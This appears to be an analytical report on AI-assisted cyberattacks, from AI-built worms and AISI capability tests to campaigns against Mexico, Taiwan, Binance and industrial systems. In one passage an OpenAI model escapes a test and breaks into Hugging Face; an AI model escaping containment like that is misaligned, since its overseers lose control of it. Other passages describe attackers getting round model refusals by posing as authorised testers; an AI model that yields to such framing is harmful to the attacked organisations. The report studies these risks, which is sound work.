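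Calif's announcement, quoted by Willison (2026), says the team took about two days to find the flaw and write the first exploit with AI, and one more week to build the worm. Calif says a worm on this scale used to take a larger team months. However, The Next Web's *Researchers used AI to build a WeChat worm* points out that Calif's own timeline runs for 19 days, from July 23, when the team learned of the flaw, to August 11, when the worm was ready. The shorter figures may include only working time.

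Calif's staff chose the target, decided how to test the worm safely and wrote instructions to guide the AI through the weak points of messaging apps. The company told the New York Times that it had to "babysit the entire process". The case is therefore evidence that AI can make experts much faster, but it is weak evidence of what a beginner could do. Security researchers use "uplift" to mean how much an AI adds to what an attacker could do without it. To measure it, Calif would have needed a similar team working on the same problem without AI.

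We also can't tell from three phones how far the worm would have spread. The calling account had to be on the victim's friend list, according to eSecurity Planet's *AI-Assisted WeChat Worm Put 1 Billion Accounts at Potential Risk* (2026). This would have protected people from strangers, but each hijacked account would have given the worm a new list of friends to call. Tencent could presumably have stopped the calls once it noticed them, so the worm's spread would have depended heavily on how quickly it did.

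Calif used a mix of open-source and leading American models, which it has not named. Researchers at the University of Toronto also built a worm in 2026, using an open-weight model from 2025. A criminal trying the same thing could start with a year-old model.

### How far open-weight models trail

To estimate how much time restricted access buys defenders, AISI tested two Chinese open-weight models and looked for older closed models with similar results. The puzzle results cover 70 puzzles with five attempts at each. For the network results, AISI gave each model up to 100 million tokens per run on The Last Ones and measured how many steps it completed. The table gives the comparisons from AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*

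| Open-weight model | Test | Closest closed model | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 (June 2026) | Puzzles | Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 4 months |
| GLM-5.2 (June 2026) | The Last Ones | Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | Just under 7 months |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | Puzzles | Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 5 months |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | The Last Ones | Did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5 | More than 7 months |

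AISI concludes that the lag is 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months for models released between January and September 2025. DeepSeek's result on The Last Ones suggests that some open-weight models are further behind in sustained attacks. AISI gives the range results less weight because it has fewer ranges than puzzles. It also can't tell whether a model that stalls lacks hacking skill or loses track of a long plan.

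These lags predate the biggest recent advances. GLM-5.2 came out two months after Mythos Preview but matched older models, so we can't infer from its results how long open-weight developers will need to reproduce a jump as large as Mythos Preview's. AISI warns against assuming that the usual lag will hold. If it did, an open-weight model would match Mythos Preview between August and November 2026, and GPT-6.2 Astra between March and June 2027.

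A lag of 4 to 12 months seems a reasonable estimate. The lower end comes from GLM-5.2's result on the puzzles, and the upper end adds two months to the longest lag from 2025 to allow for a large jump. On this estimate, anyone will be able to download a model as good at hacking as GPT-6.2 Astra by about November 2027. Even if the lag were twice as long, this would happen before the end of 2029.

Attackers also don't need to wait for open-weight models to catch up completely. If time horizons double every 4.7 months, an open-weight model 4 to 7 months behind the best model can handle tasks about 36% to 55% as long as those the best model can handle. That may be enough to attack a poorly defended company.

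The open-weight models were also cheaper. At the developers' advertised prices, a full-length run on a range cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. An attacker could run the DeepSeek model about 70 times for the price of one Opus run, but repetition doesn't help with a step the model can never complete. Safeguards did little to slow AISI's testers.

### From breaking in to causing harm

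A model's score depends partly on how many tokens the testers let it use. AISI limited its time-horizon tests to 2.5 million tokens per puzzle to compare old and new models fairly. GPT-5.5 sometimes failed one of the six longest puzzles under that limit, but solved it every time without the limit. On the ranges, the newest models tested in spring 2026 were still improving when they reached 100 million tokens, and a well-funded attacker could let them continue.

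Results also depend on the software around the model, which lets it run programs, keeps track of what it has learned and decides when to try again. Booz Allen's *The Offensive Frontier* (2026) argues that testing models in isolation therefore materially understates the risk, and reports that a leading model has carried out every stage of an attack on a real network by itself. Booz Allen has a commercial interest in this conclusion because it sells cyber services, but AISI also says that better software, a larger budget or human guidance could improve on its Zero Energy results. AISI did not measure how much the models would help a human attacker, which bears more directly on misuse.

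Active defenders would make an attack harder, but there is much less evidence about how models perform against them. GPT-6 Astra was far better at breaking in than the older GPT-5.6 Sol, solving Zero Energy in every finished run when GPT-5.6 Sol never did. But Irregular gave them nearly the same score on evasion, the skill of avoiding detection, with 52% for GPT-6 Astra and 51% for GPT-5.6 Sol. An alert security team would have many chances to notice a typical 15-hour or 42-hour attack on a real company.

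Alias Robotics' *The Unfair Advantage in Cyber Defense* describes a test in which an automated defender changed a network's settings during the attack. The attackers' success rate fell to between 0% and 55%, depending on the setup. Alias Robotics promotes its own defensive technology, so it has an interest in this result. Many smaller organisations have nobody watching their networks at night, so tests on undefended networks may be more realistic for them.

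Zero Energy ended when the model gained administrative control of the research network. A real intruder could then steal the research or install ransomware, and either could be very expensive for one company. A billion-dollar loss would usually require a very large victim, a great many victims or damage to something many organisations depend on. The harm also depends on how long the victims take to recover and who relies on them in the meantime, which testers can't measure in a simulated company with no customers.

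## What attackers have done with AI so far

Criminals and governments have used AI in real break-ins since at least 2025, and in the most automated cases AI agents did nearly all the technical work. The known victims lost data and money, but no publicly documented case comes close to a national emergency. The largest recent theft took $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance in October 2026, well above California's billion-dollar figure, but nobody has shown how much AI contributed.

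### AI as an assistant

Most criminals who use AI seem to get fairly ordinary help from it. Marcus Hutchins, the security researcher who stopped the WannaCry worm in 2017, says they mostly use tools such as ChatGPT for phishing. He explains that attackers won't pay to develop zero-days "if they can just get in for free with phishing" (quoted in Wilson, 2026, *The AI cyber threat is already here*).

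Anthropic's data on the users it bans looks different. Mishcon de Reya's *Anthropic's first year of AI Threat Intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* (2026) reports that 67.3% of 832 accounts banned for malicious cyber activity had used AI to make attack tools such as malware. Hutchins may still be right about criminals in general, because a company that monitors its users will probably catch malware authors more easily than phishers, whose messages can look like ordinary business email.

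Little of this malware uses new techniques. Paubox (2026), citing Verizon's annual data breach report, says that fewer than 2.5% of the observations involved techniques with at most one known precedent.

Zero-days are the more worrying exception. In 2026 Google identified, for the first time, an attacker with a zero-day exploit that the company believes AI helped to develop. The attacker planned to use it on a wide scale, but Google's *Read our new report on AI-powered threats and our latest defenses* says the company's discovery may have prevented that. The exploit is not known to have caused any damage.

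### Campaigns that a person directed

The Day After AI's *Anthropic Report Highlights AI Misuse in Cyber Extortion, Fraud and Ransomware* (2025) summarises a threat report that Anthropic published on August 27, 2025, covering five main cases. In the best-known case, a criminal used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, to steal data from at least 17 organisations, including healthcare providers, emergency services and government bodies. The criminal set the goal and gave Claude standing instructions, and Claude scouted networks, collected passwords, helped decide which files to take and drafted the ransom notes.

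The criminal threatened to publish the stolen files rather than encrypting them, and sometimes demanded more than $500,000. If all 17 victims had paid $500,000, the total would have been $8.5 million, less than 1% of the Californian threshold.

A larger breach followed in Mexico between late December 2025 and mid-February 2026. The security firm Gambit counted nine government organisations among the victims and found that Claude ran about 75% of the remote commands, according to VPNCentral's *AI-assisted breach hit nine Mexican government agencies, report says*. Hackread's *Hacker Used Claude Code, GPT-4.1 to Exfiltrate Hundreds of Millions* describes a program the hacker also used to send data from 305 internal servers to OpenAI's models, which produced 2,597 reports on how the government's systems were set up.

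The hacker reached 195 million taxpayer records and 220 million civil records. Mexico has about 130 million people, so these are counts of records, not people. The Mexican authorities had not publicly confirmed the attack when the press reported it, but a second security company, Trend Micro, traced the same hackers through leaked conversations with the AI. Trend Micro counted six government victims up to January 4, and Gambit counted nine over a longer period, so both could be right.

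### Campaigns in which AI did most of the work

In mid-September 2025 Anthropic detected an espionage campaign that it attributes to a Chinese state-sponsored group it calls GTG-1002 (*Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign*, 2025). The group targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and got into a small number of them. It told Claude, Anthropic's model, that the work was defensive testing for a security company.

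Anthropic estimates that AI did 80 to 90% of the tactical work. People chose the targets and stepped in at about four to six points in each campaign, for instance to approve the move from scouting a network to attacking it. Claude sometimes reported passwords that did not work, so the operators had to check its results.

The 80 to 90% figure is best read as a rough measure of saved labour. If every step would take a person equally long and staff time were the only limit, a group that handed 80% of the steps to AI could run five times as many operations with the same staff, and one that handed over 90% could run ten times as many. The real gain is probably smaller because people have to check the AI's work. We also can't tell from the figure whether the group could have broken into the same organisations without AI, though a state-sponsored group quite possibly could have. AI CERTs, which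 sells AI training, notes that some researchers urge caution because the case has had little independent validation.

A year later, criminals and lone activists were also working this way. Anthropic's September 2026 threat report describes five major hacking operations from the previous nine months.

| Attacker | Targets | AI's part | People's part | Known damage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Russian-speaking spies, linked to the group Midnight Blizzard | Over 20 organisations, mainly in Ukraine and Europe | Ran phishing, carried out parts of break-ins and rebuilt malware that security products had detected | Made each targeting decision and refined the workflows | Mail from at least eight organisations, and over 300,000 identity records from a North African agency |
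| Chinese-speaking group, including two undergraduates | About 50 organisations | Searched for software flaws around the clock and scouted government networks | Built the system, used its output and joined in during break-ins | Student data, citizen records and access to a retailer's live systems |
| French-speaking activist | 42 parties, media outlets and other political targets | Scouted targets, reviewed code and helped write exploits | Chose the targets and published the data | Access to at least 14 targets, and about 140,000 records that included political opinions |
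| Russian-speaking criminal | Hotel booking and finance platforms, then about 30 AI companies | Tested websites and exploited their flaws without supervision | Set the scope for each target and sought payment | 26 gigabytes from one victim, priced at $1.5 million to $2.5 million |
| Suspected affiliates of the extortion group ShinyHunters | Software providers and their customers, an airline and others | Did nearly all of the work in one mass theft | Set general goals and made the ransom demands | Over a terabyte from one company, and data from thousands of others |

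The ShinyHunters cases are the most relevant to catastrophic risk because they involved shared suppliers. One affiliate breached a software provider and took data belonging to about 200 of the provider's customers. In about 34 hours, the same affiliate also collected over 2,100 sets of login tokens from more than 40 companies. These tokens let whoever holds them into an account without a password. Another affiliate used Claude to help take data from thousands of organisations through a single supplier.

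This is a mild form of correlated loss. The victims lost confidential data but could presumably keep working. To shut them all down at once, the attackers would have needed a way to run destructive software on the victims' machines or to disable a supplier that none of the victims could work without. Access to a supplier's stored data doesn't necessarily provide either.

Anthropic warns against treating autonomy as a measure of harm. Several of the most serious compromises in its report came from operations in which a person directed every step. Most of the methods were familiar, such as phishing, stolen passwords and unpatched devices. Some attackers did find new flaws. The activist's exploit for the website software WordPress used an undocumented flaw and worked on at least four sites, and one of the Chinese-speaking group's workflows produced more than a dozen possible zero-days in a month.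 But these were new examples of the kinds of flaw defenders already know about. The title of the NCSC's guidance on attacks by AI agents, *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* (2026), makes the same point.

### The July 2026 attack on Taiwan

In July 2026, hackers used open-source AI agents to break into Taiwanese government systems. The Israeli security firm Dream recovered about 1,400 files from the operation, which provide unusually detailed evidence of what the agents did. SecureWorld's *Inside the First Confirmed Fully Autonomous AI Cyberattack on a Government* (2026) describes 12 waves of attack over about four days, with up to eight agents working in parallel.

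The agents mapped 21 connected systems and cracked 85 employee accounts, mostly by guessing passwords that followed a predictable pattern based on staff numbers. They then tried those accounts on other internal systems, and 84 of the 85 worked. The software had estimated a 99% chance of success. Between waves, the agents searched public sources for techniques suited to their targets. They threw out seven of their own findings as false alarms. When the underlying models refused to help, the operators presented the attack as authorised testing, the same trick that had worked on Claude.

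The known damage is modest. The attackers took more than 2,500 personnel records, along with internal passwords and network details. Dream, quoted in CyberScoop's *Researchers observe first ‘near-autonomous’ AI attack on government target in Taiwan*, says only that the system scanned a nuclear safety agency, at least seven energy companies, a government email system and some technology suppliers for weaknesses. Most scans don't lead to a breach. *Autonomous AI agents hit Asian government in four-day breach* (Lagonsin, 2026) says the operation "moved into" the nuclear safety agency and the energy companies, which goes beyond the evidence.

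Dream and the Taiwanese government also describe the human role differently. Dream calls the attack near-autonomous, while Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs says the hackers combined manual work with AI agents, according to *Taiwan says it was targeted last month in AI-driven hacking campaign* (Blanchard and Satter, 2026). Dream declined to share its data with Blanchard and Satter, so outsiders can't easily settle the matter. Both descriptions may be accurate, since somebody had to choose the target, build the system and get around the models' refusals, even if the agents then ran for hours without help. Dream says a system that works this well takes careful tuning, which suggests a capable operator.

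Nobody has established who that operator was. Liu's *Hackers used autonomous AI agents to attack Taiwan* reports that experts suspected hackers from China because of internal documents written in simplified Chinese. Neither Dream nor Taiwan has confirmed this. Focus Taiwan's *AI agents used in cyberattacks on Taiwan government websites* (2026) says the ministry attributed the attack only to an overseas source.

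Google has since reported similar cases among criminals. In September 2026 it described a financially motivated attacker whose team of AI agents compromised thousands of credentials in under six hours, according to The Hacker News' *Autonomous AI Agents Compromise Thousands of Credentials in Under Six Hours* (2026). That figure counts passwords and other means of logging in, not the number of organisations breached. SecurityWeek's *AI Is Giving Lesser-Resourced Attackers Nation-State-Level Reach, Google Warns* (2026) adds that groups linked to China, Iran and North Korea now use AI throughout their attacks, from research on targets to malware and cryptocurrency theft.

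In November, Google said that Russian-speaking hackers had run the first fully automated AI cyberattack, using a system called exploit_agent. *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack* (Otto, 2026) reports that such tools trade stealth for speed and leave obvious traces. This fits the laboratory results, in which models improved much faster at breaking in than at avoiding detection. Attacks that are this easy to detect are poorly suited to staying hidden in a well-guarded network for months.

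### The Binance theft

The Binance theft shows how hard it is to work out what AI contributed to an attack, even after an intensive investigation. *Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack* (Constantin, 2026) relays Binance's incident report, which describes a five-month operation.

In June, an engineer on the team that manages Binance's cryptocurrency wallets downloaded a developer tool that someone had tampered with. Binance noticed, replaced the computer and reset the engineer's passwords, but the attackers had already learned who the engineer's colleagues were. In September they approached another engineer, who was looking for a new job, and posed as a company that did not exist. After several interviews, including a video call with a supposed chief executive, they asked the engineer to complete a coding test, using a file that contained malware.

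On October 20 the attackers used that engineer's computer and an internal AI tool to take control of the systems of two wallet developers. Nine days later they ran a malicious script against the service that approves transfers. They emptied five wallets of 233 million units of the cryptocurrency XRP within four minutes, then moved on to bitcoin and other currencies.

The FBI blamed TraderTraitor, a North Korean group it also holds responsible for the $1.5 billion theft from the exchange Bybit in 2025. Several companies that trace cryptocurrency reached the same conclusion, though North Korea denies it. Thefts like this leave a public trail because anyone can follow the stolen coins from wallet to wallet. The software the thieves used to prepare leaves no similar trail, and Binance says they destroyed their tools and traces as they went.

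The only AI confirmed to have played a role is therefore the company's internal tool. We can infer little from this about how capable the attackers' own AI was, since an intruder can abuse any company software with access to important systems. The attack does show that giving an AI tool such access creates a new way for attackers to get in.

Experts suspect that the attackers also used AI to research targets, find weaknesses and deceive employees. Constantin (2026) states this as fact in the headline, *North Korean hackers used AI in crypto heists record $6bn Binance theft*, but explains in the article that nobody has confirmed it. Some indirect support comes from Sabin (2026), *How North Korea perfected the crypto heist*, which quotes the head of the security company Pindrop as saying that North Koreans submitted 1 in 47 job applications to its customers this year, up from 1 in 343 last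 year. Pindrop's head thinks cheap AI tools for faking video and voices explain much of the growth. But those North Koreans pose as applicants, whereas the Binance attackers posed as an employer.

The speed of the theft is weaker evidence of AI use than it may seem. Researchers at Chainalysis, one of the tracing companies, concluded that a computer must have made the transfers because no person could have approved them so fast, but an ordinary script can do that without AI. Roberts (2026), in *Binance will survive the $6.3 billion hack*, found no evidence that AI agents directly carried out the attack, but thinks the speed suggests that the attackers used AI to improve their methods.

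Early reports also disagreed about basic facts. Another tracing company, TRM Labs, said that preparations had begun only 36 hours before the theft, which is hard to reconcile with Binance's figure of five months. TRM may have meant preparations visible in the public record of transactions, such as setting up wallets. In the first few days, estimates of the amount partners had frozen ranged from $2.5 billion to $3 billion. By November 3 the figure was about $2.85 billion, or 45% of the total, which left about $3.45 billion unfrozen.

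If stolen cryptocurrency counts as lost property, the theft was more than six times the $1 billion threshold in Californian law. Even so, the wider harm was limited. Binance promised to cover its customers' losses and had restored withdrawals of the main currencies by October 31. The theft also moved wealth instead of destroying it, although the thief may spend it on weapons. The case is good evidence that attackers can cause a billion-dollar loss in a single operation, but it gives little reason to think they need AI to do it.

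### What the extortion counts imply

We can't judge from individual cases how common AI-run attacks are. Orange Cyberdefense, the security arm of the French telecoms company Orange, tracks cyber extortion, in which criminals steal data to sell or ransom. It counted roughly 1,500 cases in 2020, 7,100 in 2025 and 7,500 in the first nine months of 2026. According to Orange, criminals may have used AI tools in some of the 2026 attacks, but AI ran none of them.

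If the last three months of 2026 match the average so far, the year will end with about 10,000 extortion cases, 41% more than in 2025. The count grew by an average of about 36% a year between 2020 and 2025, and at that rate 2026 would have had about 9,700 cases. The difference of 300 cases is too small to show that AI has sped up extortion, especially since the 10,000 figure is a projection.

Much of the earlier growth came from new gangs. The number of active groups rose from 33 to 114 between 2020 and 2025, while cases per group rose only from about 45 to about 62. If AI agents were doing the work of a gang's staff on a large scale, we would expect cases per group to rise sharply. The 2025 figure doesn't show such a rise, but it predates the strongest models.

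The counts don't rule out an effect from AI. Extortion might have levelled off without it, or AI might have helped new gangs get started. The counts also don't measure the size of each attack, and they leave out espionage and sabotage, such as the 2026 attacks on water utilities and supermarket freezers.

Orange's finding that AI ran no attacks also conflicts with other reports. Cyber Management Alliance's *Major Cyber Attacks, Data Breaches, Ransomware Attacks in July 2026* (2026) lists a ransomware campaign called JadePuffer, in which an AI agent reportedly automated the "entire attack" according to one part of the entry and "key stages" according to another. Anthropic's ShinyHunters cases also involved extortion, and in one of them agents did nearly all the work. Orange may define an AI-run attack more strictly, or may have been unable to tell when AI ran one. Researchers who track extortion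 from outside can often see that a gang has claimed a victim, but they rarely see the gang's software.

AI-run extortion still seems to have been a small share of the total in September 2026, but the evidence doesn't support a share of zero.

### Why the record is unreliable

Many of the best-documented cases come from AI companies, which can monitor only their own users. CyberScoop reports that the agents in the Taiwan attack ran entirely on open-source models. If so, Anthropic would have seen none of it. The attack became known because Dream obtained the attackers' files, and Trend Micro's account of the Mexican breach relies on leaked conversations. Careful attackers don't leave such material behind, so the public record probably overrepresents careless ones.

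The most capable states probably hide their capabilities best. Hutchins suspects that China, Russia and the United States are stockpiling advanced zero-day exploits, and points out that outsiders see only the ones that get used. The absence of a much larger attack so far is therefore weak evidence that these states lack the means to launch one, and better evidence that they have had no reason to.

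Other biases make the threat look worse. Anthropic says its published cases are the most notable it found, not typical misuse, so we can't use them to estimate how the average criminal works. Security companies also gain customers when people are alarmed. Dream sells to governments and operators of critical infrastructure, and its account of the Taiwan attack gives those customers a strong reason to buy better defences. Taiwan confirmed that the attack took place and that AI agents were involved, but the more dramatic details rest on an archive that Dream has not shared.

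Claims that an attack is the "first" of its kind deserve particular care. In August 2025 the security firm ESET announced that it had found PromptLock, which it called the first known AI-powered ransomware. PromptLock turned out to be a prototype by researchers at New York University, who had uploaded it to a public malware-scanning site during testing. ESET had already said that it looked like a proof of concept, but many headlines left that out. That November, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2025) reported that real attackers were using malware that relied on AI to change its behaviour while running.

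The claims about autonomy also conflict. News reports in August 2026 described the Taiwan attack as the first fully autonomous attack on a government. Google's November case can be the first fully automated attack of any kind only if the Taiwan attack involved more human work than those reports suggested, which the Taiwanese ministry's statement implies it did. There is no agreed standard for how much human work an attack can involve and still count as automated.

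Sometimes the victim can't tell whether there was a human attacker. According to DigitalXRAID (2026), when Hugging Face disclosed its July 2026 break-in, it knew that an autonomous AI system had carried out the whole intrusion but not where the system came from, so it reported the break-in to law enforcement. The intruder turned out to be the OpenAI model that had escaped from a test. If nobody had traced it, the incident could easily have been classed as one of the most advanced criminal attacks on record.

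## Attacks on power, water and other physical systems

Victims of most cyberattacks lose money or data. Cyberattacks can kill people mainly through operational technology, such as the machines that treat water or distribute electricity. An attack on these machines can injure people directly, or kill them by cutting off heating in winter or the power for a home oxygen machine.

Attackers reached physical equipment several times in 2026. They spoiled food, started fires and changed the water pressure in some American towns, with no known deaths. Such attacks are still rare. Waterfall Security Solutions, which sells protection for industrial sites, counted 57 cyberattacks with physical effects worldwide in 2025, according to TechTarget's *OT attacks shift from recon to physical control, raising stakes*. Orange Cyberdefense counted about 7,100 extortion cases that year.

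### What stands between an intruder and the machinery

An intruder who steals an office worker's password at a power company is still several steps away from causing a blackout. A well-run company keeps the computers that control its equipment on a separate network, with only a few guarded links to the office. But managers want live production figures and technicians want to fix faults from home, so companies tend to add more links. Some small operators connect their equipment straight to the internet, which removes this barrier.

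The intruder also has to understand the plant. Most industrial equipment is controlled by a programmable logic controller, a small, rugged computer that opens valves and starts motors. Help Net Security's *What stops attackers wrecking industrial plants is knowing how* (2026) explains that sending a command to a controller has been easy for years, but knowing which command will break something is hard. At an Israeli food producer, an intruder who understood refrigeration flooded the compressors with liquid carbon dioxide and destroyed them. Engineers spent most of a week rebuilding the system. By contrast, ZionSiphon, a malicious program aimed at Israeli water plants, had an unfinished component for raising chlorine levels and a programming error that made it delete itself.

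Many dangerous plants have safety systems that work independently of the main controllers. If the pressure in a tank gets too high, a relief valve opens or a separate computer shuts the process down. In 2017, attackers got into the safety computers of a Saudi petrochemical plant with a program called Triton, but they made a mistake and the computers shut the plant down. A more careful attacker might have disabled the computers, but a purely mechanical relief valve has no software to attack.

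Staff can also run a lot of equipment by hand. In December 2015, Russian hackers cut power to about 225,000 Ukrainian customers by opening circuit breakers remotely. Workers drove to the substations and closed the breakers themselves, and the power was back within about six hours.

Stuxnet shows how much work it once took to get past such barriers. The worm, discovered in 2010, damaged centrifuges at Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz. Most researchers attribute it to the United States and Israel, which have not acknowledged it. The plant's control network was not connected to the internet, so the worm travelled on USB sticks. It used four zero-days in Windows and did damage only when it found Siemens controllers attached to the particular motor drives that Natanz used. It then changed the centrifuges' speed while showing the operators normal readings.

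Development of the Stuxnet worm had begun by 2005, and the New York Times reported that Israel had tested it on centrifuges like Iran's. Outside analysts estimate that it destroyed about 1,000 centrifuges in Iran. Nobody is known to have died, and Iran went on enriching uranium.

AI would make part of that work much easier today. Mythos Preview found zero-days in every major operating system in about a month, and current models can write code for industrial controllers. But the attackers would still have needed stolen plans showing how Natanz was wired, and they would still have wanted real centrifuges to test on.

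### What models can plan

In October 2026 the security company Frenos published tests of how well AI models plan attacks on industrial systems. *AI is getting better at hacking power, water systems* (Sabin, 2026) reports that the study covered ten unnamed models and nearly 17,000 tests. In 2,520 of these tests, a model received information about possible targets and had to plan a complete attack to achieve a specific objective.

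| Models | Success rate on complete plans |
|---|---|
| Three best models | About 90% |
| Three models that Frenos considered to be at the frontier | 17.9% to 31.9% |
| Best foreign open-weight model | 36.2% |
| Best American open-weight model | 5.2% |

If Frenos divided the attempts evenly, each model made about 250, so luck can't explain the gap between 90% and 36%. Oddly, three frontier models did worse than an open-weight one. They may have refused some of the requests, but this is hard to check without knowing which models they were.

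The study tested the models' plans without trying them on real equipment. If a plan has five steps and each has an 80% chance of working in a real plant, the whole plan will work only about a third of the time. Frenos also has a financial interest in the results, because it sells security to the companies that such results alarm. However, it gave the models fairly simple software, and its co-founder Harry Thomas thinks better tools could have improved their scores.

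The open-weight result matters most for misuse. If open-weight models are also 4 to 12 months behind the best closed models at this skill, one will reach the 90% level between about February and October 2027.

Simulated attacks also provide some evidence. *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* describes an AISI cyber range with a seven-step attack on an industrial control system. AISI compared seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026 on this range and its simulated office network. Multiplying the computing budget by a given factor improved performance by a roughly constant amount, with no sign of levelling off. A later version of Mythos Preview has since completed the industrial attack. This is better evidence of practical skill than a written plan, although a simulation leaves out many of the complications of a real plant.

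### What attackers have done

The best-documented recent attacks show little connection between the use of AI and the amount of physical damage.

| Target | Was AI used? | Physical harm |
|---|---|---|
| Monterrey water utility, early 2026 | Yes, for most of the technical work | None known |
| Small US water systems, summer 2026 | Not shown by August | Changed water pressure in some towns |
| British power plant, summer 2026 | Not shown | Four-day shutdown |
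| French freezers and small hydroelectric plants, October 2026 | Not shown | Spoiled food, at least 15 fires and moderate effects on the hydroelectric equipment |
| Freezers across Europe, November 2026 | Unknown | Spoiled food |

The attack on the water utility in Monterrey was part of the breach of Mexican government organisations in which Claude ran about 75% of the remote commands. Dragos' *AI in the Breach* draws on more than 350 files from the intrusion. The attacker got into the utility's office network in January 2026 and told Claude to gather information about it. Claude found a server that linked the office to the industrial equipment, worked out the server's purpose and identified it as a valuable target. It then read the manufacturer's documentation, compiled a list of likely passwords and tried them in bulk. None of them worked, and Dragos found no evidence that the attacker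 reached the industrial systems.

Dragos, which specialises in industrial security, concludes that current AI models make industrial equipment easier for attackers to notice but don't give them new ways to attack it. That change is still significant, because the attacker had shown no interest in industrial systems and little knowledge of them, and went after a water utility's controls only once Claude had pointed them out. Sensible passwords were enough to stop the attempt, but it took place before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, so a similar attacker may be able to do more now.

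The attacks on American water systems did more physical harm. In late July, Minnesota officials disclosed attacks on more than 30 systems but did not ask residents to change their drinking-water habits (ABC News, *Minnesota water systems hit with cyberattack, state officials say*, 2026). Michigan then reported attacks on nine systems and said all were operating safely (Associated Press, *FBI investigates as Michigan joins Minnesota in reporting cyberattacks*, 2026). Sabin's *AI is supercharging hacks of everyday utilities* (2026) reports that hackers affected water pressure in some towns and that officials issued precautionary boil-water notices. Low pressure can let contaminated groundwater into the pipes, so the notices made sense even if the treatment equipment was working.

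By late August nobody had shown that AI played a part in those attacks. However, US agencies warned that month in *Defending Against an Active Threat to Siemens S7 Series PLCs* (NSA, CISA, FBI, DOE and EPA, 2026) that hackers were using AI-generated scripts against Siemens controllers in several industries, including water. The agencies judged that this activity was probably reconnaissance for later disruption, so it may have been separate from the attacks that changed the water pressure.

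The targeted Siemens controllers belong to the same product family that Stuxnet attacked. This time the hackers combined AI-written code with a free software library and looked for controllers exposed to the internet. The agencies think AI greatly reduces the expertise and time needed to write such tools. Some attackers don't need to write any. Help Net Security describes a group, probably linked to Iran, that has used their manufacturer's own software to connect to exposed American controllers since at least March 2026, and has changed the data on operators' screens.

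Less is known about the British power plant. The Telegraph reported that hackers backed by Iran forced it to shut down for four days, with no effect on the country's wider power supply. Sabin writes that an expert at the industrial security company Nozomi Networks had medium confidence that the same hackers were also responsible for the American water attacks.

On the night of October 11, hackers changed the defrost settings of freezers at about 700 French sites, mostly supermarkets. *Activités cyber offensives menées par des acteurs iraniens liés au CGRI* (CERT-FR, 2026), a French government report, records heavy losses of stock and at least 15 fires. It attributes the attack to Shahid Kaveh, a unit of Iran's Revolutionary Guards, which it says also targeted small hydroelectric plants. According to *France Blames Iran for Supermarket Fridge Hack* (Poireault, 2026), the French government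 called this the first cyber campaign on its territory aimed purely at sabotage.

A second wave three weeks later hit businesses in at least 11 countries, according to Alexander Martin's *France blames Iran for fridge cyberattacks, says some caused fires* (2026). Some freezers heated to 50°C. The French report does not attribute this wave to anyone. The attackers also reprogrammed cold rooms at three sites of France's national blood service before staff intervened, according to IntelFusions' *France blames Iran's IRGC for supermarket fridge attacks* (2026). The attack on the blood service came closest to endangering patients, since hospitals can't do some operations without stored blood.

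The attackers had little need for AI. ABC News' *European supermarket fridges got hacked. Again. Here's what to know* (2026) quotes the head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre as saying that the French controllers were connected to the internet with default passwords. Many were old models that no longer received security updates. CERT-FR doesn't mention AI. It says the same Iranian unit had already claimed attacks on Israeli refrigeration equipment in the spring, so the unit probably knew how to attack these systems. *Second wave of suspected cyberattacks hits supermarket freezers across Europe* (Martin, 2026) reports that Belgium's cybersecurity agency said it did not yet know whether AI was involved in the November attacks.

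### Whether AI supplies the missing expertise

John Hultquist, chief analyst of Google's threat intelligence group, argues that industrial systems were protected because few people knew how to attack them, and that AI now supplies that expertise. The Monterrey case and the warning about Siemens controllers support this. Attackers once had to buy a device or study its manuals before they could target it, but a model can now do much of the reading for them.

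Others doubt that general knowledge is enough, because plants vary so much. Two power stations of the same design may have different wiring, settings and repairs, so a plan that works at one may do nothing at the other. An attacker who wants to hit many plants may have to study each one.

But the details of a particular plant are often in documents on its office network, where an intruder can steal them. A model could read thousands of pages of drawings and equipment lists much faster than a person. States already do this kind of research. Process Online's *OT cyber adversaries increasing real-world impact* (2026) reports Dragos's finding that a group called KAMACITE systematically mapped industrial control systems across American infrastructure in 2025. AI could let a smaller group do the same, or a large one cover more plants.

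The freezer attacks also show that differences between sites offer little protection when many of them use the same mass-produced product. The hackers didn't need to know anything about a shop to ruin its food. Small water systems may be vulnerable to the same kind of correlated loss if many of them use the same controllers and leave them exposed.

Manual operation is a stronger defence, but it requires enough trained people nearby. An electricity company can send crews to a few dozen substations more easily than to a thousand. Staff also have to realise that something is wrong, and the freezer hackers changed the alarm thresholds so that nobody would notice for hours. Switching to manual operation doesn't help if the attack has already destroyed the equipment.

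Hultquist is probably right about crude sabotage of common equipment, where the attacker needs only public knowledge and an exposed controller. The argument is weaker for a precise attack on a large plant, where a model's mistake could alert the staff or trip a safety system, and the attacker may not get a second try. But an attacker who only wants disruption can tolerate mistakes, since unexpected commands may also disrupt industrial equipment.

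### How many people cyberattacks have killed

No publicly confirmed cyberattack has killed large numbers of people by sabotaging equipment. The best evidence of deaths comes from ransomware attacks on hospitals.

It is hard to show that a cyberattack killed a particular patient. In 2020 a woman died after ransomware at a hospital in Düsseldorf forced her ambulance to go to another city. Prosecutors investigated but could not show that the delay had caused her death. In 2024 ransomware disabled a company that processes blood tests for several London hospitals. One of the hospital trusts later said that a long wait for a blood test result was among the factors that contributed to a patient's death.

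Statistical studies can detect deaths that individual investigations miss. *Hacked to Pieces?* (McGlave, Neprash and Nikpay, 2023) compared outcomes at hospitals with and without ransomware attacks for patients on Medicare, the American public insurance programme mainly for people over 65. It estimated that the attacks killed between 42 and 67 of these patients from 2016 to 2021, or about 7 to 11 a year. The true total is probably higher because the study left out everyone with other insurance. Even so, the estimated Medicare deaths over all six years only roughly match California's threshold of more than 50 people in a single incident.

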